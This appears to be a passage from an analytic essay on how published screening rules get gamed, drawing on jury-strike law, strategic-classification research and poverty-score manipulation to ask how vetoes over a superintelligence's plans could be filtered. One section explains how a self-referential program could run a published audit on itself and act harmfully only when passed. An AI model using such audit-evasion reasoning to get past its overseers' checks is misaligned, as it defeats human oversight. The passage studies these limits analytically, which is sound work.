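From 2006 to 2018, California's intermediate appeal courts decided 683 cases about prosecutors' strikes and found error in 18 of them, or 2.6 percent. The state supreme court found error in 3 of 142 cases over 30 years. Semel and colleagues cite these figures as proof that the test failed. Other states had similar records. By 2010, according to McMurdie and colleagues, more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had raised the issue and none had won a reversal on it.

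The 2.6 percent figure leaves out strikes that trial judges blocked, because defendants appeal only when a judge has let a strike stand. It therefore doesn't measure how often the filter caught lawyers who lied about their reasons. Some of the strikes that survived appeal were presumably honest, but the low rate also largely reflects how willing the judges were to examine lawyers' reasons. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, granted relief in 15 percent of the California cases it later reviewed, even though it had to apply a standard that made relief harder to get. The two sets of cases are not identical, but a nearly sixfold difference is hard to attribute to clever prosecutors.

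The state supreme court also stopped many objections at the first step, before lawyers had to give reasons for their strikes. In a 2008 case it held that using 20 of 23 strikes against women did not even suggest discrimination. The US Supreme Court had told it in 2005 to lower the bar for this step. It decided 42 first-step cases after that and found no error in any of them. Prosecutors did not need prepared excuses to win those cases. In other cases, judges supplied reasons that the prosecutor could have given but had not. When judges defer this much, screening will fail even if nobody tries to game it.

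Even judges who examine the evidence closely disagree. In *Miller-El*, a case with an unusually strong record, Breyer counted 23 judges who had considered the evidence over 17 years, of whom six found a violation and 16 did not.

Prosecutors continued to strike Black jurors at a higher rate under *Batson*. In North Carolina's capital trials, they struck 52.6 percent of eligible Black jurors and 25.7 percent of the others. But this disparity doesn't establish their motive. In one survey that Semel and colleagues cite, 61 percent of Black respondents and 26 percent of white ones did not trust the courts to give a fair trial. A prosecutor who strikes everyone with that opinion, regardless of race, will remove a much larger share of Black jurors than of white ones.

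Not every biased strike is strategic. Trainers repeatedly told prosecutors to trust their gut, and a prosecutor who calls a Black juror sullen may believe it, even if he would not have noticed the same expression on a white juror. Someone with a veto over a superintelligence could deceive himself in a similar way. If he resents his neighbours' good fortune, he might persuade himself that he only minds the noise. He would then pass any test of sincerity without having studied the criteria.

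### Lists of forbidden reasons

In 2018, Washington's supreme court adopted General Rule 37, which requires a judge to disallow a strike if an objective observer "could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, whatever the lawyer intended. The rule also lists reasons that are presumptively invalid, such as a juror's distrust of the police. California passed a stricter version in 2020, which has applied to criminal trials since January 2022. *The new California law on peremptory challenges* (Aarons, 2025) lists that law's thirteen presumptively invalid reasons, including a juror's neighbourhood, clothes, unemployment, receipt of state benefits and ability to speak another language. A judge can accept one of these reasons only if the lawyer shows by clear and convincing evidence that it has nothing to do with the juror's group and bears on the juror's fairness. Reasons about demeanour fail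 unless the judge can confirm the behaviour and the lawyer can explain why it matters to the case.

Courts had in effect been publishing a list of reasons they would accept for a veto. These two states replaced it with a list of reasons they would reject, which a lawyer can get around by giving a reason that isn't on it. McMurdie and colleagues quote a prediction that lawyers would "simply shift" to "an endless number" of others.

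California's drafters seem to have anticipated this. The thirteenth entry on their list covers any reason that applies equally to a juror from another group whom the same lawyer questioned but did not strike, even if the two jurors have nothing else in common. In the example with twelve white jurors, giving four reasons used to protect the prosecutor because hardly anyone matched on all four. Under the new rule, a match on any one of them counts against him, so following the old advice to pile up reasons gives the defence more chances to find a match.

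People screening vetoes could likewise check whether an objector has let similar actions pass. Someone who vetoes a reservoir because the river is sacred, but did not object to a dam upstream, would have to explain the difference. The check needs a record of comparable decisions, however, and an extortionist who has read the rule could object to both projects to pass the check.

California courts have also looked beyond the wording of a reason. Aarons describes a 2024 appeal in which the prosecution had struck a Hispanic woman for "lack of life experience". The court found that this reason rested partly on her lack of employment, which is on the list. The presumptions can be overcome, however. In another 2024 case, the appeal court upheld the strike of a juror who believed that the police were racially biased and repeatedly admitted that she would struggle to judge officers' testimony fairly.

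These rules block some honest strikes. Frampton and Osowski (2024), in *The End of Batson?*, emphasise that the new laws forbid certain justifications even when the lawyer's motive is beyond reproach. California's judges must disallow a strike if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would see group membership as a factor, a threshold the law sets below an even chance. If a filter rejected every veto with at least a 40 percent chance of being malicious, six in ten of the vetoes rejected right at that threshold would be honest. Rejecting them would be worthwhile only if a malicious veto that stands does at least one and a half times as much damage as an honest one that fails.

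Legislators could accept this for juries because excluding a group does harm whatever the reason, and because a lawyer who loses one strike still has others. But an honest objector to a superintelligence's plans whose veto is rejected might lose a home or a way of life.

The objective observer test is also harder to apply to extortion than to discrimination. A prosecutor who discriminates wants to win the case and isn't offering to withdraw his strike for money. His motive has effects a judge can see. The judge can check whether he also struck white jurors who gave the same answers. With an extortionist, the judge would need to know whether he would still veto if nobody could ever pay him, and there is no comparison group of people who have no prospect of being paid.

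Washington's appellate courts reversed one decision about a strike between 1995 and 2017, and at least eight in the first few years of General Rule 37. A lower bar for reversal would produce more reversals even if lawyers behaved exactly as before, so the increase is not yet evidence of fewer discriminatory strikes. The state's chief justice reported in 2021 that the rule appeared to be deterring discrimination, but he too thought that only abolishing the strikes would end it.

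### How prosecutors prepared for the new list

Two training documents written before California's law took effect suggest different responses to it. *AB 3070*, a bulletin for prosecutors named after the law, called the law's goal laudable but criticised it for ruling out "many common sense reasons", and gave no advice on getting round it. In slides dated February 2021, a trainer went through lawyers' usual reasons for vetoing jurors one at a time and explained how to manage without them.

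This trainer thought that banning several of the reasons would not trouble a competent prosecutor, since nobody asks jurors about welfare or children born outside marriage anyway. The trainer said the rule on occupations affected only a few jobs, such as teaching and social work, and that the prosecutors' association might be able to supply statistics on the racial make-up of other jobs. The trainer advised prosecutors to ask more questions of jurors who had had a bad experience with the police, to find out whether they could challenge the juror for cause or get the juror to promise to treat police witnesses like any others. Prosecutors who were still nervous, the trainer suggested, could make fewer strikes.

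Some of this advice is about finding reasons the list doesn't cover, but asking more questions and striking fewer people is roughly what the reformers wanted. A California court held in 2023 that the new procedure does not cover challenges for cause, so a prosecutor who can't strike a juror for distrusting the police may try to remove the same juror that way. He then has to show the judge that the juror would be unfair, which is much harder than reading a reason from a list. If lawyers respond to the list by gathering real evidence, their adaptation improves the result. But the slides record only what one trainer recommended, so they don't show what prosecutors went on to do.

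### Why most civil cases escaped

California's rule was due to extend to civil trials on January 1, 2026, but a law signed in October 2025 prevented most of that. The rule is now permanent in criminal cases and applies only to specified civil ones (California Courts, 2025). These are cases about civil rights violations, the civil commitment of a person, and damages from hate crimes (GovBuddy, *SB 645*, 2025). Lawyers in other civil trials still face the older three-step test.

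Two arguments for the exemption are relevant to vetoes. Civil lawyers told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that a fixed list can rule out a relevant reason. When a police officer sues their own department for punishing a whistleblower, for example, a juror's distrust of the police matters to the case and need not be a proxy for race. The lawyers also argued that judges can spot patterns in criminal cases because the same prosecutors' offices appear repeatedly, whereas most people who bring a civil suit do so once. The legislature partly accepted this second argument, and a judge may now consider an office's past strikes only if the office is a public body. Most veto-holders would also be first-timers, so screening their vetoes would be more like screening strikes in civil cases than in criminal ones.

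### Arizona gives up the strike

In 2021, Arizona's supreme court considered two proposals, one modelled on Washington's rule and one to abolish peremptory strikes. It chose abolition, effective January 2022, and Arizona became the first state to end the strikes. Frampton and Osowski interviewed the people involved and found that many of them regarded the Washington approach as "too woke", which helps explain how a conservative court adopted Marshall's remedy. Supporters also argued that abolition would spare judges from guessing at lawyers' conscious and unconscious motives.

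McMurdie and colleagues compared juries from 2019 and 2022 in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live. They measured how far the minority share of the jury fell below the minority share of the people who turned up for selection. For non-white jurors, this gap shrank by about a third in criminal trials and a sixth in civil ones. For Hispanic jurors, it shrank considerably in criminal trials but grew in civil ones. The Hispanic share of juries rose by 15 percent in criminal trials and fell by 4 percent in civil ones.

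Opponents had warned that more biased jurors would be seated and more trials would end in deadlock. Criminal juries failed to agree in 27 of 409 trials in 2019 and in 13 of 195 in 2022, just under 7 percent in both years. With so few deadlocks, these figures can't rule out a rise or fall of about four percentage points in the true rate.

This before-and-after comparison has no other county or state as a control. The number of criminal jury trials had halved, so the cases may have differed too. Arizona also raised jurors' pay in 2022, which could have let more poor people stay through selection. The lead author, a judge, had co-written the petition for abolition. The improvement in criminal juries is plausible, but these figures can't establish how much of it came from ending the strikes.

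Halper and Kashner used a stronger design to study convictions. They collected court records from Maricopa County and from New Mexico, which kept its strikes, and inferred from surnames which defendants were Hispanic. They measured how much more often juries convicted Hispanic defendants than others tried on the same charges in the same year, and compared how this gap changed in the two places after Arizona's reform. The gap fell by 13.3 percentage points in Maricopa County relative to New Mexico (standard error 5.0), so the data are compatible with a drop of about 3 to 23 points. Hispanic defendants had been about 8 points more likely than others to be convicted, and after the reform they were about 6 points less likely.

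The drop was largest for judges in whose courtrooms the gap had been widest, which fits the explanation that strikes had been causing the gap. Halper and Kashner also checked trials that a judge decides without a jury, where abolition should have made no difference, and found no significant change. But there were so few of these trials that the margin of error is more than 40 points either way, so they could have missed an effect as big as the one they found for juries. They had no data on who sat on the juries. They also had to assume that any change in the strength of cases going to trial was the same for Hispanic defendants as for others.

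If the estimate is roughly right, strikes were affecting verdicts despite more than thirty years of screening under *Batson*. Prosecutors may have been lying about their reasons, but honest strikes against people who distrust the police could have had the same effect. Abolition also removed the defence's strikes, so the change in verdicts may not be due to prosecutors' strikes alone. Arizona didn't need to know which explanation was correct, because abolition ended all strikes, whether they came from a pretext, an unconscious prejudice or an honest reason with a lopsided effect.

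Arizona could abolish lawyers' vetoes because judges can still remove an unfit juror for cause. Courts there now ask whether the juror is biased instead of asking why the lawyer objects. Critics replied that biased jurors can simply promise to be fair, and that the change gives too much power to judges, who have their own biases. Doing the same with a superintelligence would mean abolishing the veto over its actions and letting people try to prove that an action would harm them. An extortionist would lose his leverage, and nobody would have to work out his motives. But the believer in the sacred river would have no injury to prove, and the system that the veto was supposed to restrain might well judge everyone's proof.

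## How much accuracy does a published rule lose to gaming?

Nobody could measure how much accuracy the courts lost as prosecutors learned the accepted reasons, because only the prosecutors knew their real motives. Measuring such a loss requires knowing the truth about each person and comparing it with the rule's result, both when people know the rule and when they don't. Three economists did this in Kenya, with rules that predicted people's characteristics from how they used their phones. Publishing the rule raised the typical error by 23 percent. Designing the rule to account for gaming removed more than half of that increase. A filter on vetoes could do better or worse, depending mainly on how easily people can change what it measures and how much that ease varies from person to person.

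### How far people move

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The decision-maker first publishes a rule. People then change their features as far as the benefit justifies the effort, and the decision-maker applies the rule to the changed features. The decision-maker should therefore choose the rule that will work best after people respond, even if it may classify their original features poorly. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but they found an efficient method that works under certain assumptions about how hard features are to change.

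*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) models the gaming of a linear rule, which multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *β* and adds up the results. A person gains one unit for every point of score. Moving a feature a distance *d* from its natural value costs them *cd*<sup>2</sup>/2, where *c* is their manipulation cost. The marginal cost, *cd*, rises with distance while the marginal gain stays at *β*, so people stop when the two are equal, at *d* = *β*/*c*. With many features, *β* becomes a list of weights and a matrix of costs *C* replaces *c*. The matrix also allows for changes in one feature that make another easier to change. Behaviour then shifts from *x* to *x* + *C*<sup>−1</sup>*β*.

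If one feature has a weight of 1, someone with a manipulation cost of 2 shifts it by 0.5, and someone with a manipulation cost of 0.1 shifts it by 10. The effort offsets half of what each of them gains, so the second person gives up 5 to raise their score by 10 points.

The score rises by *β*²/*c* because the weight *β* affects both how far people move and how much each unit of movement adds to the score. Doubling the weight on a feature therefore quadruples the inflation. A designer who relies heavily on one excellent indicator of sincerity gives people a strong reason to fake it.

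### Why differences between people do the damage

If everyone has a manipulation cost of 0.1, everyone who games the rule raises their score by 10. The decision-maker can subtract 10 from every score and make the same decisions about these people as before publication, so the rule loses no accuracy among them. But each of them has spent 5 on gaming for no benefit, and anyone too scrupulous to game ends up 10 points behind.

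Now suppose half of the people have a cost of 2, half have a cost of 0.1, and the decision-maker can't tell which is which. Scores rise by 5.25 on average. Subtracting 5.25 from every score leaves the first half 4.75 points too low and the second half 4.75 points too high. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik called the result "muddled information", because a high score may come from the quality the decision-maker is looking for or just from a talent for gaming.

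For vetoes, the worst case is that malicious people are better at gaming the rule than honest people. Suppose an honest objector has a natural score of 6 and a manipulation cost of 2, while an extortionist has a natural score of 0 and a manipulation cost of 0.1. After the rule is published, the honest objector scores 6.5 and the extortionist 10. If their costs were swapped, they would score 16 and 0.5, and gaming would make them easier to tell apart. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) compares this helpful kind of gaming to Spence's signalling. It is less likely with vetoes, because an extortionist who expects a large payment can practise and hire help.

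When manipulation costs vary for reasons unrelated to honesty, the usual remedy is to give the feature less weight. Suppose that its natural value is exactly what the decision-maker wants to know, and that it varies between people with a standard deviation of 5. Ignoring the feature and treating everyone as average gives a typical error of 5. Using it at full weight, with the same two groups of gamers and the average shift subtracted, gives an error of 4.75, so publication has destroyed nearly all of its value. At a general weight *β*, the squared error is

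(1 − *β*)² × 25 + *β*⁴ × 4.75².

The first term is the information lost by underweighting the feature, and the second is the noise from gaming. The total is smallest at a weight of about 0.6, where the typical error is 2.6. So a published rule can still be useful if its designers know roughly how much manipulation costs vary from person to person.

Revising the criteria whenever people find a way round them may not make them accurate. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this process with numbers chosen to make manipulation matter a great deal. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and about 4,200 once the simulated people responded. Refitting it to their new behaviour moved the weight onto other features, which people then gamed, and refitting it again moved the weight back. After a thousand rounds the rule was still alternating between two bad versions. A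 rule that allowed for gaming from the start had a squared error of about 7. Refitting worked much better in simulations based on the real Kenyan data, where the rule came close to the gaming-aware one after about four rounds but then began to get worse.

### The phone experiment in Kenya

The experiment ran in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020 with 1,557 smartphone owners. They installed an app that recorded more than a thousand features of their phone use, such as how many texts they sent. The researchers modelled the app on those of Kenyan digital lenders, which use similar data to decide whom to lend to. Borrowers have learned to game these lenders' apps. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

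The researchers first recorded how people behaved in weeks without incentives. They then measured manipulation costs by paying people to change one feature at a time, for example with 12 shillings for each incoming call (a shilling was worth about one US cent). The estimated cost for sending texts was 0.035, so a payment of one cent per text should produce 1/0.035, or about 29, extra texts a week. The estimate for outgoing calls was 0.48, so the same payment should produce about two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

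In the last stage, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were high earners. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn for any number of calls and texts. The researchers also varied the rule at random. The standard rule for income added 0.625 shillings per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 per text sent, because better-off people called more and texted less. The rule designed to account for gaming lowered the amount per call only slightly, to 0.542, but cut the deduction per text to 0.107 and put some weight on evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

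The researchers had surveyed the participants, so they knew what each one should have received. The table gives the typical payment error, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publication raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 points). The paper's other headline figure, 9.3 percent, compares the gaming-aware rule when published with the standard rule when hidden, so it measures the increase in error from switching rules and publishing at the same time. Publishing the gaming-aware rule raised that rule's own error by 11 percent, from $3.71 to $4.13. By the paper's measure, the gaming-aware rule reduced the loss from transparency by 59 percent, but with a standard error of 18.7 points, the true reduction could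 be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of it. The 2020 version of the paper put the two headline figures at 23 and about 8 percent, and the *American Economic Review* published the final article in 2026.

Participants who saw the formula responded to it, though not very precisely. About 75 percent of their estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 39 percent among people who had to guess. Without the formula, people who tried to look like high earners often did the wrong things.

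The results also support Frankel and Kartik's explanation of why gaming reduces accuracy. The appendix to the final article, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), compares several models by how well they predicted which published rules would do best. A model in which people shifted their behaviour but had no unexplained differences in gaming ability predicted about as badly as one in which nobody gamed. Adding those differences improved the predictions considerably.

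The 23 percent rise in error understates how much of the rule's information gaming destroyed, because phone use was a weak guide to income to begin with. It explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error only about 1 percent larger than the rule's. When a rule adds so little accuracy, even modest gaming can make it worse than having no rule. A filter on vetoes could easily have the same problem, since nobody has found a strong outward sign of sincerity.

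The stakes were also low. Participants could earn about ten dollars in a week, and most had only a few days to work out what to do. Someone with a veto over a superintelligence's plans might gain a fortune and have years to prepare. Payments also rose smoothly with the score, whereas a veto either stands or fails.

Designers of a veto filter could copy the method, however. They could pay volunteers to fake each kind of evidence, see how much payment it takes, and set the weights accordingly. Rough estimates might be enough. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their predictions correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), yet in simulations a rule based on them predicted income much better than the standard rule did, and intelligence barely worse. But the designers would have no equivalent of the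 survey. The economists could ask people their income before anyone had a reason to lie about it, then fit the weights to the answers. To do the same for vetoes, designers would need a collection of past vetoes already known to be honest or malicious, or volunteers told to play extortionists, who may not behave like real ones.

### Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

In Colombia, the stakes were higher and the rule had a cut-off. The government scored households from 0 to 100 on their living conditions, and those below a threshold qualified for social programmes. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials received the formula in the late 1990s, household scores clustered just below the threshold, with a sharp drop immediately above it. Björkegren and colleagues (2020) report that the manipulation was worth about 7 percent of the national health and social security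 budget. There were also stories of people hiding their possessions and "borrowing and lending children".

Bunching of this kind follows from the same costs. If passing is worth *G* and the score needs to move by a distance *d*, gaming is worthwhile when its cost, ½*cd*², is no more than *G*, so people will move up to √(2*G*/*c*). For the pretender in the cake example, who has nine cakes to gain, that limit is 3 points at a manipulation cost *c* of 2 and about 13 at 0.1. People further away don't try, and people within that distance move just far enough to pass. Designers can therefore watch for a cluster of vetoes that barely satisfy the criteria, which suggests gaming even if no single veto looks suspicious.

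The Colombian bunching was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. If so, how hard manipulation was for households mattered less than how hard it was for officials, who can alter a form with almost no effort. A filter on vetoes would have the same weakness if people who run it or gather its evidence wanted certain vetoes to pass.

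Some evidence from Indonesia points the other way. In a nationwide experiment, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2018) had the government add questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. Television sales and actual SIM card ownership did not change, which suggests that people did not alter how they lived to game the census. But in a later survey, households that had been asked about televisions reported owning fewer of them (16 percent fewer, according to Björkegren and colleagues), though this effect faded with time.

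People changed what they told an interviewer but not what they bought, as the model predicts if lying about a television is easy and doing without one is hard. The result is reassuring only about filters that rely on conduct, not those that rely on statements. Even that reassurance is limited, because the experiment tested the effect of being asked about an item. Nobody gave the households the formula or told them how much a television would count against them.

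### Can a bad program pass any audit?

According to a 2025 argument, some bad program can pass any given published audit, a bleaker conclusion than that of any of these studies. The argument relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, a result from the 1930s which implies that one can write a program that obtains and uses a copy of its own text. Given an audit that reads a program and always answers "pass" or "fail", one can therefore write a program that runs the audit on itself, does something harmful if the answer is "pass", and behaves perfectly if the answer is "fail".

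The audit must misjudge this program, which is harmful if the audit passes it and harmless if the audit fails it. Every audit therefore makes at least one mistake. An audit can keep out all harmful programs by failing everything, but one that never fails a harmless program must pass some harmful one. A designer of veto filters faces the same choice between rejecting some honest vetoes and upholding some malicious ones.

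The theorem doesn't show how common such programs are, or whether anyone would write one. Even easy tricks can go unused. When Björkegren and colleagues asked people to predict how Kenyans would game the phone rules, one respondent pointed out that two friends paid by the second could leave a line open all day. Yet payments hardly affected the average length of participants' calls. The theorem also doesn't apply to every audit. If programs have to finish within a fixed time and can receive only a limited range of inputs, an audit with enough time can try every input and make no mistakes.

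The theorem about self-reference isn't really an argument against publication either. The troublesome program exists as a piece of text even if the audit is secret, and publication only makes it easier to write. The theorem is also about programs whose complete text the audit can read, whereas a filter sees only a few facts about a person. Even without the theorem, a filter must treat an honest objector and an extortionist alike if they present the same facts.

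But publication gives a pretender something similar to the self-auditing program. If the filter is software and its full text is public, he can test drafts of his objection before submitting one. Suppose each draft independently has a 5 percent chance of passing. Twenty drafts would give him a 64 percent chance of finding one that passes, and a hundred would give him more than a 99 percent chance.

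### When imitation is nearly free

An AI adviser could write those drafts in minutes and explain which details of the person's life to emphasise. The closest thing the Kenyan participants had was the calculator with sliders. In the model, an adviser lowers *c*. The table continues the earlier example, in which half of the people find gaming twenty times as easy as the other half. It shows what happens as everyone's manipulation cost changes by the same factor. An error of 5 means the feature is useless.

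| Manipulation costs | Best weight for a published rule | Typical error at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| As in the example | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| A tenth as high | 0.17 | 4.4 |
| A hundredth as high | 0.04 | 4.9 |

The feature loses almost all of its value even though the adviser helps everyone in the same proportion. People move by *β*/*c*, so when every *c* falls to a tenth of its former level, the gap between how far good and bad gamers move grows tenfold. The best rule ignores a feature that anyone can fake, so careful design can't prevent this loss.

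An adviser might instead make everybody equally good at gaming, which would raise all scores by the same amount, and the designers could in theory subtract it. This would work only if scores could rise without limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, a 10-point shift would put both an honest objector who starts at 6 and an extortionist who starts at 0 at 10, and subtraction could not separate them again. The same pooling occurs with messages that take no effort to send. Cover letters on Freelancer.com moved partway toward pooling once workers had a tool to write them.

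Features that depend on other people should be harder to game. In Kenya the estimated cost of receiving one more text was 0.037, but the cost of receiving texts from one more *person* was 6.04, about 160 times as high. Finding a hundred people to send texts takes more work than getting a hundred texts from one friend. By analogy, a filter could give more weight to testimony from many unconnected people who knew about the objection before the veto had any value. An adviser might help to recruit witnesses, but couldn't easily fake such testimony after the fact. However, a believer who has kept her convictions to herself would have no such testimony, while a well-connected extortionist would have plenty if he had complained about the reservoir for years in the hope of being paid to stop.

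## Do secret, vague or random criteria work better?

If the designers kept the criteria secret, pretenders would have nothing to rehearse. Hiding the formula kept errors lower in the Kenyan experiment, but veto-holders would have far longer to work out the criteria than the participants did, and honest objectors wouldn't know the criteria either. Secrecy works best when honest people would pass without knowing the criteria and pretenders can't discover them. Vetoes don't meet either condition well, though secrecy about which claims will be checked is easier to defend.

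### When people guess a hidden rule

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measures the harm from openness by dividing a designer's error when people know the rule and game it by the error when nobody games it. This ratio makes secrecy look better than it is, because it assumes that people stop gaming a rule they can't see. People guess at hidden rules, and sometimes they work together to uncover them. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula behind SCHUFA credit scores.

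In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as a rule's error rate when it is hidden and people act on their guesses about it, minus its error rate when it is published. If the price is positive, the rule is more accurate when published. The rule already allows for gaming, so its threshold is higher than it would be if no one changed their behavior in response.

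One of their simulations shows how a small error in guessing can do great damage. People's natural scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer wants to accept everyone above zero. Anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points before the effort stops being worthwhile, so the designer sets the bar at 2. If the bar is public, everyone above zero reaches it and nobody below zero finds the effort worthwhile, so the designer accepts exactly the right people.

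Now suppose the bar is hidden at 2 and everyone guesses 1.9. People climb to where they think the bar is, so nearly everyone who deserves to pass stops at 1.9 and fails. The rule wrongly rejects 48 percent of the population, which is 95 percent of the people it should accept. On natural scores, moving the bar from 2 to 1.9 would change the outcome for only 0.6 percent of people. If everyone guesses 2.1 instead, only people with natural scores between 0 and 0.1 give up, about 4 percent of the population.

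Cautious people would therefore aim a little above their best guess and avoid most of the loss. In Ghalme and colleagues' main simulations, people aim exactly at that guess, so the simulations probably overstate the damage.

In this model, secrecy changes decisions in only one way, by failing some people who would have passed under the published rule. It improves accuracy only if most of those people deserved to fail, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases where it does. But secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published rule made, so if it changes the outcome for more than twice as many people as the published rule misjudged, it must reduce accuracy. A secret filter on vetoes would probably also reject more vetoes, both malicious and legitimate, and its designers would have to hope that most of the extra rejections were of malicious ones.

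Ghalme and colleagues also used about 20,000 real loan requests from Prosper, a lending platform, to simulate how applicants would respond to a hidden rule. Secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, the hidden rule refused about half of the creditworthy ones who would have passed under a published rule. One applicant would have been approved on her real record, but the platform had refused all but one of the contacts she learned from, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was refused.

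These results conflict with the Kenyan ones, where hiding even the gaming-aware rule reduced errors. One likely reason is that payments in Kenya rose smoothly, so a near miss reduced the payment only slightly, whereas a loan application, like a veto, either succeeds or fails.

### Learning from old versions of the rule

People can also learn a hidden rule from its history, as university applicants do when they look up last year's cut-off scores. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied a decision-maker who revises a rule as mistakes come to light. People can see the old versions but not the current one, so they respond to a weighted average of the old ones. The most recent old version has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a longer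 memory. When γ is close to 0, only the latest old version matters much. When it is 0.9, a version loses half its weight in about seven rounds.

Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by up to about 1/(1 − γ). This factor is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The extra mistakes happen because people take time to forget an old rule. Suppose the decision-maker replaces a long-standing wrong rule with the right one. People who deserve to pass keep preparing the evidence that the old rule required, and the new rule rejects them. After *n* rounds the old rule still has γ<sup>*n*</sup> of the total weight, and people switch when this falls below a half. That takes 7 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 69 if it is 0.99, so the factor of ten is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. If the decision-maker had published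 the new rule, people would have switched at once.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. An adversary picks who turns up and in what order, the decision-maker doesn't randomise, and some available rule would make no mistakes if people responded to it. The decision-maker also learns after each case whether the decision was right. The bound can get worse when many different kinds of people can make themselves look alike. But if there are only a few candidate rules, a cautious method limits mistakes to roughly the number of rules. An ordinary secret filter might therefore do much better than the bound.

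In this model, a decision-maker who starts with the right rule and never changes it makes no mistakes, even if the rule is secret. The harm comes from revising a hidden rule, and the designers of a veto filter would want to revise theirs to stay ahead of pretenders. New criteria each year would catch extortionists who had rehearsed last year's answers, but also honest objectors who had used last year's cases to decide which facts to bring. The designers would seldom find out which vetoes had been honest, so they couldn't tell which group they were mainly catching.

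### Lotteries over criteria

Designers could instead publish several possible rules, with the odds of each, and draw one at random. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found that the timing of the draw matters a great deal. If the rule is drawn after people choose their evidence, they can respond only to the overall chance of passing with each kind, so they pick the kind with the best odds, just as they do when messages are free. If people can choose among twenty free disguises, an adversary who picks the cases can make the decision-maker err at least ten times as often as the best fixed rule would.

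Announcing the result of the draw before people respond works much better. Over time, the decision-maker's mistakes per case approach those of the best fixed rule. In two of Ahmadi and colleagues' methods, the decision-maker occasionally announces a rule that accepts everyone. Nobody then needs a disguise, so the decision-maker sees people as they are and can work out how every other rule would have treated them. A veto filter could copy this only by occasionally upholding every veto, and even then an extortionist who expected to need his disguise again would keep it on.

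A lottery can also make gaming unprofitable. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg that randomness can make a rule more accurate, and that under the best random rule people are better off not manipulating it. Suppose that faking one point on a ten-point scale costs a pretender a tenth of what a successful veto is worth to him. If each point raises the chance of success by nine percentage points, faking is never worthwhile. An honest objector with a natural score of 6 then has a chance of success 54 percentage points higher than an extortionist with a score of 0. But if an AI adviser cuts the cost of faking by 90%, each point can add only 0.9 percentage points, and the gap shrinks to about 5.

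*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a related problem in the workplace. An employee has two tasks and knows which one is easier for them. The employer doesn't know, and wants both done. Simple published pay schemes can't get every kind of employee to work on both tasks. The employer can instead announce that a random draw will decide which task earns more. An employee who dislikes risk then divides their effort more evenly, in case the task they neglect is the one that earns more. Jeremy Bentham argued similarly in 1830 that candidates for civil service examinations who don't know which part of the subject will come up have to study all of it.

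Employees want higher pay for bearing the risk that this uncertainty creates. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is better than the random one if the employee hardly minds risk, has no private knowledge of which task is easier, or works for an employer who doesn't much need the two tasks balanced. The random scheme can beat every published one when, for example, the employee only slightly prefers one task.

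The analogy with vetoes is imperfect, because studying the whole syllabus educates a student, but rehearsing every sign of sincerity doesn't make a pretender sincere. Uncertainty can only make pretending more expensive. Suppose there are five kinds of evidence, each costing *c* cakes to fake, and the filter examines one at random. Each fake adds a fifth to his chance of winning nine cakes, which is worth 1.8 cakes, so he fakes only if *c* is below 1.8. If he knew in advance which kind the filter would examine, he would fake it at any cost below nine.

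Openly demanding all five would deter the same pretenders, since five fakes cost more than nine cakes whenever *c* is above 1.8. But the lottery is less work to run, because the filter examines one item instead of five. It is also easier on honest people, because an honest objector who lacks one of the five passes four times in five instead of never.

### Broad standards in place of precise rules

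Lawyers have long debated whether precise rules are better than broad standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them by timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. "No veto from anyone who has asked for money" is a rule, and "vetoes must be made in good faith" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work for people to interpret and for courts to apply. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later.

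That is an argument for rules if the designers care about honest objectors who can't afford advice. But Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that vague standards make tax law and contracts harder to game, because people can't satisfy the wording while defeating its purpose.

However, a standard becomes more precise each time somebody applies it. The credibility test in *Batson* was very broad, but prosecutors drew their lists of accepted reasons from published rulings. A filter applied to thousands of vetoes would produce the material for such a list much faster.

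### Several checks at once

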